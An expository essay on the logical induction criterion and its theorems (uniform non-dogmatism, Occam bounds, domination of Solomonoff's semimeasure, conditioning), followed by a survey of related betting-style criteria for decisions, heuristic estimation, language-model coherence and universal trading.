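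This theorem covers only one sentence at a time, which is too weak for theories with infinitely many axioms. A reasoner who starts from pure logic might give each standard axiom of set theory a 50% chance, independently of the rest. Her probability for the first n axioms together would then be 2⁻ⁿ, which tends to 0, so she would regard set theory as certainly false without being dogmatic about any single axiom.

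Uniform non-dogmatism guarantees that if a program can list the sentences φ₁, φ₂, … and they are all consistent with the theory and with one another, then their limiting prices all stay at or above a single ε > 0. If φₙ is the conjunction of the first n axioms of set theory, a logical inductor therefore assigns positive probability to set theory as a whole, provided that set theory is consistent.

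The proof needs a series of traders because each can gain only a limited amount, so no single one would exploit the market. The ninth trader buys at most ten shares, each for less than 10 cents, so it risks less than $1. In a world where all the φ's are true, ten shares are worth $10, so it gains at least $9. In general, the kth trader buys up to k + 1 shares at less than 1/(k + 1) dollars each and can gain at least k dollars. If the theorem were false, every trader in the series would eventually buy all its shares.

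Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by mixing traders from far along the series, giving trader number j × 2ʲ a weight of 1/2ʲ. For j = 10, this is trader number 10,240 with a weight of 1/1,024, so it contributes at least $10 in some plausible world. The traders in the mixture can together lose at most $1, so the mixture is ahead by at least $9 in that world. Since j can be arbitrarily large, the mixture's possible gains have no upper limit.

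Uniform non-dogmatism makes the third row harder to defend. A reviewer asked for natural examples where the algorithm from *Inductive Coherence* outperforms earlier methods. Soares replied that the canonical example is giving positive probability to the complete, consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic, which is a case of uniform non-dogmatism, so MIRI's researchers already knew the property as a test. He added that Demski's prior fails this test because it treats the infinitely many axioms of induction independently. That can't be true of the version in *Inductive Coherence*, which accepts or rejects a program's entire output at once and so may accept all the axioms in one step. Garrabrant and colleagues even credit Demski with being the first, to their knowledge, to state the requirement formally. Garrabrant's *History* doesn't list uniform non-dogmatism among the goals, perhaps because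 one of the two algorithms he was trying to combine already had it.

The Occam bounds make the single-sentence theorem quantitative. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ, in a programming language where no complete program is the beginning of another. For every logical inductor there is a constant C above 0 such that, if the theory does not refute φ,

limiting price of φ ≥ C × 2^(−κ(φ)),

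and if the theory does not prove φ, the limiting price is at most 1 − C × 2^(−κ(φ)). Each extra bit of complexity halves the guaranteed minimum, so the minimum for a 20-bit sentence is 1,024 times that for a 30-bit one. In the proof, each trader in another such series spends at most 2^(−κ(φ)) dollars on φ. These amounts add up to no more than $1 over all sentences, so the trader can watch every sentence at once. The name refers to Occam's razor, but the theorem sets only a floor, and a complicated sentence may still have a high price.

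### Comparison with Solomonoff's predictor

Solomonoff's theory describes an ideal predictor of sequences of 0s and 1s, based on a universal semimeasure M. For a finite string σ, M(σ) is roughly the probability that a universal computer running a random program prints output that begins with σ. M is called a semimeasure because some programs stop printing after σ, so M(σ0) and M(σ1) can add up to less than M(σ). M gives every computable sequence a positive probability and favours simple ones, but no program can calculate it exactly.

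A logical inductor can make the same kind of prediction. Garrabrant and colleagues add to its language a series of new statements b₁, b₂, b₃, …, one for each bit, about which the theory says nothing. Let P(σ) be the limiting price of the claim that the bits begin with σ. They prove that there is a constant C above 0 such that

P(σ) ≥ C × M(σ) for every finite string σ.

The same constant applies to strings of every length. If C were 1/1,000, the inductor's probability for the bits that appeared would always be at least a thousandth of M's. Over a million bits, that is a negligible disadvantage per bit. In the proof, the kth trader buys strings priced at less than 1/(2(k + 1)) of the probability M assigns them, and never spends more than $1. The expected value of its shares under M is more than 2(k + 1) times what it paid, and some string must pay at least the expected value.

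The domination is strict, meaning that no constant works in the opposite direction. To prove this, let each bit in a sequence correspond to a program, and call the sequence correct if it has a 0 for every program that prints 0 and a 1 for every program that prints 1. The other bits can be anything. These requirements are consistent, and one can list them by running all the programs in parallel, so uniform non-dogmatism implies that P gives the set of correct sequences a positive probability. M gives this set probability 0. Otherwise, one could compute a correct sequence by choosing, for each bit, the value M favours among sequences with a suitable beginning, and computability theory shows that no program can compute a correct sequence. P(σ) can therefore exceed M(σ) by any factor for strings σ that begin a correct sequence.

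One cannot get a logical inductor from Solomonoff's theory by treating the bits as truth values of sentences and conditioning on more axioms of Peano arithmetic each day. The probability that Solomonoff's universal semimeasure assigns to the axioms tends to 0, and the conditional probabilities may not be well behaved.

These theorems concern limiting prices, so they do not show that the inductor predicts well on any given day. The comparison with M is also less even than "strict domination" suggests. A program can approach M(σ) from below, so each approximation is a guaranteed minimum. No program can do this for the limiting prices, and Garrabrant and colleagues give this as the reason the prices can outperform M on arithmetic.

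### Conditional probabilities

The conditional probability of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ. On early days this ratio can exceed 1, because the market may not yet have learned how "and" works for these sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a market that prices "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent, which would make the ratio 1,200%. They therefore cap the conditional probability at 1, and also set it to 1 when the price of ψ is 0.

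Conditioning a logical inductor's prices on a sentence ψ gives a logical inductor for the original theory with ψ as an additional axiom. The reasoner can also add axioms one by one, conditioning on the first n of an efficiently computable sequence on day n. For example, she could start with no mathematical axioms and condition on those of Peano arithmetic in turn to obtain a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic.

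To prove this, Garrabrant and colleagues show how to copy any trade in the conditional market using ordinary shares. Suppose ψ costs 50 cents and "φ and ψ" costs 20 cents, so the conditional price of φ is 40 cents. A trader buys one share of "φ and ψ" and sells 0.4 shares of ψ, and the two trades together cost nothing. If ψ is false, both shares are worthless, so he neither gains nor loses. If ψ is true, he gains 60 cents when φ is true and loses 40 cents when it is false, as if he had bought φ for 40 cents. A trader who could exploit the conditional market could therefore exploit the original one.

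The copy divides by the price of ψ, or of the first n axioms, so that price must not come too close to 0. Uniform non-dogmatism keeps it above some fixed positive amount on all but finitely many days if the enlarged theory is consistent. If ψ contradicts the theory, the result holds trivially. Once the deductive process has exposed the contradiction, no plausible worlds remain, so no trader's plausible net worth can grow and any prices satisfy the criterion. This is one reason the criterion gives no guarantee about counterpossible questions, such as what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false.

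### Markets with ruined days

The proof about conditional prices also has to deal with the finitely many days on which the axioms' prices are too low. Garrabrant and colleagues replace those prices with $1. They can do this because changing the prices on finitely many days never affects whether a market satisfies the criterion, a theorem called closure under finite perturbations. Few people would have asked for this property, which lets someone set every price to $0 on day 23 and still have a logical inductor.

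Most of the proof deals with traders whose trades depend on old prices. Suppose a trader exploits a market by buying, each day, a number of shares equal to the day 1 price of some sentence, which was 0.5. If that price is changed to 0, the trader will never buy anything. A new trader with 0.5 written into its program avoids this problem. From the last altered day onwards, it makes the same trades as the original, so their net worths differ by at most a fixed amount, and the new trader therefore exploits the altered market.

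In his comments, Soares quotes a similar objection to inductive coherence from one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. The adviser objected that a system could claim to be certain of something it had not proved and still be inductively coherent, as long as it would correct itself with more computing. He or she wanted to know whether a fixed system behaves reasonably, and doubted that behaviour in the limit was the right thing to study. Soares defended MIRI's choice of problem without rebutting the objection. He answered that research on fixed systems was worthwhile but that the machine learning community was well placed to do it, while MIRI was trying to fill basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning.

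Any standard that depends only on limits has this leniency, whether or not it involves betting. The Benford test, coherence in the limit, inductive coherence and the classical definition of calibration all concern what happens as time goes on, so a market that meets any of them would still meet it if its prices were badly wrong on one day.

But a standard need not depend only on limits. The Garrabrant inductor caps the winnings of each trader on its list, and the definition could include such caps. A market that gave away shares on day 23 could then fail the criterion if a trader near the top of the list took enough of them. This definition would have drawbacks, because the order of the list is arbitrary and the caps soon become too large to matter. Garrabrant and colleagues chose a simpler condition that requires no list or amounts. It is therefore fair to say that allowing such days makes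 the criterion a flawed account of good reasoning, although fixing the flaw would make it much less simple.

### Many theorems from one condition

Garrabrant and colleagues argue that because so many desirable properties follow from the criterion, it probably captures part of what it means to reason well about logic. They compare this with the Dutch book argument's support for probability theory. One could reply that these results are to be expected, because the criterion denies unlimited profit to every efficient strategy and so implies any property whose absence some efficient trader could exploit. The more strategies the definition covers, the more properties it will imply, whether or not they have anything to do with good reasoning.

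Counting theorems also exaggerates the support, because many of them overlap. Timely belief in theorems is the special case of learning frequencies where the frequency is 1. Recurring calibration follows from recurring unbiasedness, and non-dogmatism follows from the Occam bounds.

The reply doesn't explain everything, however. A condition on every strategy in a large class could easily be impossible to satisfy, and this one is impossible if traders may switch abruptly from buying to selling. It also isn't obvious beforehand that a reasoner who distrusts her future beliefs or dismisses set theory must be offering someone an unlimited profit. But nobody can make money from a reasoner merely because she is slow or spends her time on unimportant sentences, and efficiency and decision rationality are among the desired properties that the criterion doesn't deliver.

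Garrabrant adopted the criterion because it implied coherence in the limit and good frequencies, so those properties give it little independent support. The properties in the third row are better evidence, much as a hypothesis gains more support from data that weren't used to construct it.

Even this evidence should count for less, because Garrabrant and colleagues could word the theorems to fit what the criterion implies. The gradual threshold in the self-trust theorem is a reasonable change, since a sharp threshold would fail on paradoxical sentences. They state non-dogmatism for limits because the day-by-day version fails. That change is harder to justify, because good reasoning doesn't require being able to price an open conjecture at 0 on day 23. They acknowledge that there is "ample room to disagree" about how well their algorithm achieves desiderata that it meets only in the limit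 or with slowly vanishing errors.

Closure under conditioning is probably the best evidence of the group. It uses the ordinary definition of conditional probability, apart from the cap, and the conditioned beliefs satisfy the full criterion rather than a weakened desideratum. A reasoner who adopts a consistent new axiom by conditioning on it therefore keeps every property that follows from the criterion.

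## Other problems approached by stating a betting or consistency criterion

The logical induction criterion sets a standard for probabilities but doesn't specify how a reasoner should act on them. Since 2016, researchers have looked for comparable standards for choosing actions, weighing informal mathematical arguments and training language models, with widely varying success.

### Choosing actions

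A reasoner could take whichever option has the highest expected reward according to a logical inductor. But a bet on what would happen if she took an option is void when she doesn't take it. If she wrongly believes that an option is worthless, she never takes it, so no trader can profit from her mistake and she may never correct it. Occasionally choosing at random would settle such bets, but Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, did not want to require rational agents to randomise, so they stated a separate criterion for decisions.

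Each day, an agent faces a finite set of options, takes one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also announces an estimate of that reward. The theory doesn't define what the other options would have paid. A "hypothesis" is a rule that recommends an option each day and promises a certain reward for taking it. Given a class of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within some time limit, the agent must meet two conditions:

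1. In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate on infinitely many days, the agent must test it by following its recommendations on some days. As the days of rejection go on, the total reward from these tests, minus the total promised, must fall without limit.

The agent can therefore go on ignoring an attractive promise only if its tests keep showing that the promise is too high.

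Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with an offer that leads a perfect reasoner into contradiction. One option pays 50 cents. The other pays $1 if the agent's own program takes the first option, and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew it would take the first option would prefer the second, and vice versa. To apply the criterion, consider the hypothesis that always recommends the first option and promises 50 cents. Its promise is right in every test, so the agent can reject it on only finitely many days. From some day on, the agent's estimate is therefore at least 50 cents, and by the first condition its average reward must be at least that high. Taking the second option pays nothing, so the agent must learn to take the first almost every time.

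Other proofs follow the same pattern of finding an efficient hypothesis that delivers its promised rewards, which implies that the agent must do at least as well. If some efficiently identifiable option guarantees a certain reward each day, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average guaranteed reward. A similar result holds for options whose rewards only look random. For example, suppose the agent is repeatedly offered a choice between a fixed sum and a distant binary digit of π, paid in dollars. If nobody can predict the digits efficiently, the agent learns to take the digit when the fixed sum is below 50 cents.

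An auction satisfies the criterion. Each hypothesis has an account and bids its promise, or its whole balance if that is smaller. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the option and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) for the ith hypothesis on day n. Since no account goes below zero, the agent's total estimates can exceed its total rewards by no more than the total allowance. In this example, the total allowance is about 12 after 1,000 days and about 24 after a million, so the average overestimate approaches zero. Each hypothesis's allowance adds up without limit, so one that the agent rejects forever must have lost that money by promising more than it earned.

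The auction only has to find the highest bid, so it avoids the Garrabrant inductor's search for balanced prices and runs only slightly slower than the hypotheses. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, apart from trivial cases, no agent meeting the criterion can run within the hypotheses' time limit. But the guarantee holds only as the number of days goes to infinity. With the allowance above, the tenth hypothesis would need more than 10²¹ days to outbid a rival that always bids 0.5. Replacing n with √n reduces this to under 700 days, but then the agent could still be overestimating its rewards by 0.1 on average after 1,000 days.

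The criterion also puts few limits on how such agents treat one another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if both cooperated. Two agents that meet the criterion can learn to cooperate even though each considers only its current reward. They can also come arbitrarily close to any other outcome that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves, including outcomes barely better than mutual betrayal. The criterion does not imply coherence either, and the paper leaves open whether a modified version could.

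### Weighing arguments that are not proofs

Mathematicians often have good reasons to believe claims that they can't prove. About one in ln N of the numbers up to N is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs of twin primes below N, and therefore infinitely many in total. Christiano, Neyman and Xu call this default assumption the presumption of independence in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). New considerations can overturn it. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. The same argument gives the same first estimate for pairs x and x + 1, but one of the two numbers is always even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

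A logical inductor would raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture on seeing this argument only after learning from experience that such arguments tend to be right. Christiano and colleagues, then at the Alignment Research Center, wanted a program that responds to the argument itself. They call it a heuristic estimator. It takes a formally defined quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. It doesn't have to find the arguments, just as a proof checker doesn't have to find proofs.

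They listed six properties that such an estimator should have:

1. Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
2. Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates, and likewise for multiples.
3. If someone can prove that a quantity is at least 0, some argument makes the estimate at least 0, whatever other arguments accompany it.
4. Irrelevant arguments do not change the estimate.
5. Repeating or reordering arguments does not change it either.
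6. If no argument connects two quantities, the estimate of their product is the product of their estimates.

The fourth and sixth properties are informal because the paper does not define "irrelevant" or "connects". In 2022 its authors knew of no estimator with all six properties. Simple candidates fail, such as an estimator that takes the midpoint of the best proven bounds. Suppose all anyone can prove about A and B is that each equals 0 or 1. The estimator then gives 1/2 to each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates add up to 2, although the four quantities always add up to 1.

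Logical circuits were suggested as an easier place to start. The task is to estimate how often a circuit of "and", "or" and similar gates outputs 1 on random inputs. For one small circuit, treating the inputs to every gate as independent gives an estimate of 30/64, or about 47%. The true frequency is 25%, and the estimate is wrong because two of the gates share an input. A more elaborate method tracks chosen correlations but often returns "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

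Two years later, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) still described the heuristic estimator as a hypothetical algorithm, but added the principle that it should not be able to predict its own errors. Its estimate of the estimate it would make with more arguments should equal its present estimate. The paper's example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Before any calculation, the estimate should be 20 × 4.5 = 90. After a proof that the first of these digits is 5, it should be 90.5, and once all twenty digits are known it should be 78, the true sum. Before seeing the first proof, the estimator should expect its next estimate to be 90.

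A logical inductor obeys a similar rule, no expected net update. This is a theorem, because a trader could profit from any lasting violation. For a heuristic estimator, the rule is a separate requirement, and Christiano and colleagues point out that a program could satisfy it by recognising any question about its own later estimates and answering with its present one, without estimating anything else well.

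They therefore also tried a requirement that refers to actual errors. Fix a distribution of problems and some easily calculated predictor X. An estimator is accurate with respect to X if

the average of (true value − estimate) × X is 0,

so that X carries no linear information about the error. In one test problem, estimating the expected product of normally distributed variables that may be correlated, they proved that finding an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard. This means that it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical puzzle, which researchers believe no polynomial-time program can do. Approximately accurate estimates are feasible under some assumptions about the predictors, but the general case is open. So part of the obstacle may be the problem itself, whatever the order in which people approach it.

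### Training language models against small traders

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) uses Dutch books both to define understanding in a language model and to train for it. The model's price for a statement is the probability it gives to an affirmative answer when asked whether the statement is true. A trader at level k may bet on at most k statements connected by a rule of logic. At level 2, it can bet on a statement and its negation, or on the same statement in two formats. Level 3 adds rules such as transitivity (if A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C).

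The trader may buy or sell at most one share in total and is judged by its profit in the worst logically possible case. Suppose the model gives 70% to a statement and 50% to its negation. Selling half a share of each brings in 60 cents and costs 50 cents whichever is true, a guaranteed profit of 10 cents. The model is said to understand a vocabulary to degree (k, ε) if no trader at level k can guarantee a profit of more than ε. For a fixed k, a program can check this in polynomial time, but checking for complete coherence is NP-complete, so probably no fast method exists.

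Dragonevskiy also argues that perfect imitation of text produces incoherence. Suppose one author asserts φ, another denies it, and the first wrote 70% of the text in one style and 30% in another. A model that reproduces this text exactly will give φ a probability of 70% or 30% depending on the style of the question. A trader can then buy at 30 cents and sell at 70, gaining 40 cents a share. The paper's theorem gives 40 cents as the guaranteed profit, but a trader limited to one share in total could only buy half a share and sell half, gaining 20 cents. The argument is sound for a pure imitator, but it doesn't apply directly to the models in the experiments because they were also trained to follow instructions.

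The first experiment measured four such models, with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Dragonevskiy had decided to end the project if the median guaranteed profit was below 0.05 for every model. The medians met that condition, ranging from 0.000 to 0.024, but the project continued because a later look at the data showed larger profits between formats, averaging 0.151 for the smallest model and 0.064 for the largest. The training experiments that followed had their own written success criteria.

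The first of these experiments trained the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, both to answer factual questions and to minimise the profit of the best level 2 trader. In two of the four runs, the model became coherent but less accurate, which can happen, for example, if a model answers 50% to everything. The next experiment therefore added a score that penalised wrong probabilities for statements of known truth. The table gives the guaranteed profits on new statements, including those from a repetition on a model from another family.

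| Model | Training | Profit from negations | Profit between formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Facts | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Facts and score | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Facts, score and trader | 0.0015 | 0.041 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Facts | 0.086 | 0.125 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Facts, score and trader | Below 0.0001 | 0.061 |

Without the trader, the score alone (third row) more than halves the profit from negations but does not improve consistency between formats. Adding the trader did not reduce accuracy on new facts, which was 84.8% for the smaller Qwen model with the trader and 83.2% with facts alone. In a further test, a small network learned to place 75% of its budget on valid bets, up from about half, without being told which bets were valid.

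Training a model with 7 billion parameters was less successful. The profit from negations fell from 0.118 to zero, but the reduction between formats narrowly missed its target, and one run in four ended with an accuracy of only 51%. Even before training, this model gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 for almost everything, so its low incoherence was partly due to overconfidence. According to the theory, training at level 2 should have left level 3 unaffected, but incoherence on transitivity fell in all ten of the smaller model's runs.

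These results come from a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The success criteria are in the author's own dated files rather than a public registry, and most of the test statements come from the same templates as the training statements.

Even if the results hold up, the guarantee is much weaker than that of the 2016 criterion. Like Hacking's condition, it allows a model to go on giving late digits of π a 90% chance of being a 7, because Dragonevskiy's traders must guarantee a profit on each small set of bets separately. The guarantee doesn't imply that a model learns from experience, so the training needed a separate score for truth. No theorem shows that training will reach a given ε, either. The weaker standard does have the advantage that one can measure it in a fixed system on a given day, whereas no finite record of prices is enough to determine whether a market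 satisfies the logical induction criterion.

### A market for every trader

*Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) proves a theorem that may seem to threaten the whole approach. For every trader whose program always finishes and returns an exact number of shares to hold, there is a computable sequence of prices on which the trader never makes a profit and is losing money from its first trade onwards.

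Each new price is set by running the trader's program on the price history so far. If the program buys, the next price falls by a fixed percentage, and if it sells, the next price rises by the same percentage. Suppose the trader buys one share at $100, sells one short in the next period and then does nothing. With moves of 10%, the prices are $100, $90, $99 and $108.90, and the trader loses $10 in the first period and $9 in the second. Svozil presents this as a restatement of known methods rather than a new impossibility result.

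Svozil's theorem rules out a trader that profits in every market by constructing, for each trader, a market in which that trader does not profit. The 2016 criterion reverses the order of the quantifiers, since a logical inductor is a single market that no efficient trader can exploit. The price of Svozil's asset can also move freely against the trader, whereas a share in a sentence is worth $1 or $0 depending on whether the sentence is true, which the market cannot change. The theorem is therefore not evidence for or against the existence of logical inductors.

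A later part of the paper is closer to the logical induction criterion, because the trader has limited credit and succeeds if its gains are unlimited. Suppose each price move is up or down by a fixed percentage, and record the moves as a sequence of bits. No computable trader succeeds exactly when the sequence is computably random, which is a standard definition of randomness. A program cannot generate such a sequence, because a trader that contained the same program could stake everything on each move and double its money every time. So no computable market of this kind withstands every computable trader if computing time is unlimited. Garrabrant and colleagues faced the same obstacle with prices for sentences and avoided it by limiting traders to polynomial time.

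### Proof methods, earlier solutions and weaker versions

Logical induction had three advantages to look for in the other cases: a built-in method of proof, earlier partial solutions, and a requirement that could be weakened until an algorithm met it.

| Problem | Built-in method of proof | Earlier partial solutions | Weakening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | Find a trader that profits from the failure | One algorithm for frequencies and one for coherence | Efficient, continuous traders with limited losses |
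| Choosing actions | Find a hypothesis that keeps its promises | Logical inductors; algorithms for following expert advice | Only rewards that the agent receives count |
| Heuristic estimation | None | Random models of the primes; flawed estimators for circuits | Approximate accuracy, in some cases |
| Coherent language models | Find a profitable bet, but only on a few linked statements | Measures of incoherence; training on fixed lists of rules | At most k statements per bet |
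| Universal trading | The trader's program yields a market that defeats it | Strategies for particular markets | Only by restricting the markets |

The work on decisions resembles logical induction most closely. Algorithms for following expert advice are usually designed for low regret, meaning that the agent should earn nearly as much as it would have by always following the best expert. A deterministic agent cannot achieve this on the adversarial offer, because whichever option it takes, the other would have paid 50 cents more. Oesterheld and colleagues replaced regret with a requirement about the rewards the agent actually receives, which an auction could meet. Their theory is not an independent test of the approach, because they took part of their inspiration from logical induction, and one of them, Demski, had worked with Garrabrant on logical uncertainty since 2013. Their paper states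 the criterion before the algorithm but doesn't say which they found first.

Researchers in heuristic estimation had partial solutions and were willing to weaken their demands. By 2022, Christiano and colleagues had already given up the attractive idea that each further argument should improve the estimate. Suppose three unknown quantities are each 1 or −1 and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that the first is 1 raises the estimate to 1, but if the other two are −1, the true sum is −1 and the estimate has become less accurate. The problem lacks a single condition from which the six properties follow. Much like the seventeen desiderata before 2016, its list of properties is exact in some places and vague in others, and it doesn't help in finding an estimator. One comparison is not enough to establish that the lack of such a condition stalled the search, since estimating quantities from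 arbitrary arguments may be harder than pricing sentences in the limit.

The 2016 criterion may be stricter than it needs to be. Suppose a market quoted a logical inductor's limiting prices every day. These prices are coherent and reflect everything the inductor will ever learn, yet an efficient trader can exploit them. To see roughly why, add new statements b₁, b₂, b₃, … whose truth values the theory does not constrain. For each statement in order, the trader chooses "true" or "false", whichever costs less in combination with the earlier choices. A share that pays $1 if the first n choices are all correct then costs at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. The trader buys one such share on each day n, spending at most $1 in total. After n days, some plausible world still makes every choice correct, and in that world the shares are worth n dollars. A full proof would have to replace the trader's abrupt choices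 with gradual ones.

In an online discussion of logical induction, one participant described a weaker condition, weak logical induction, that would accept such constant prices. The participant didn't define the condition, but recalled a result about it from memory, warning that it may have required further technical assumptions. If a method for turning the output of any deductive process into prices satisfies the weak condition for every deductive process, it also satisfies the original criterion for every one. The weak condition would then admit additional markets only if someone had tailored them to a particular deductive process, which the participant regarded as foreknowledge rather than induction. The work is unpublished, and the participant credited most of the proof to Sam Eisenstat.
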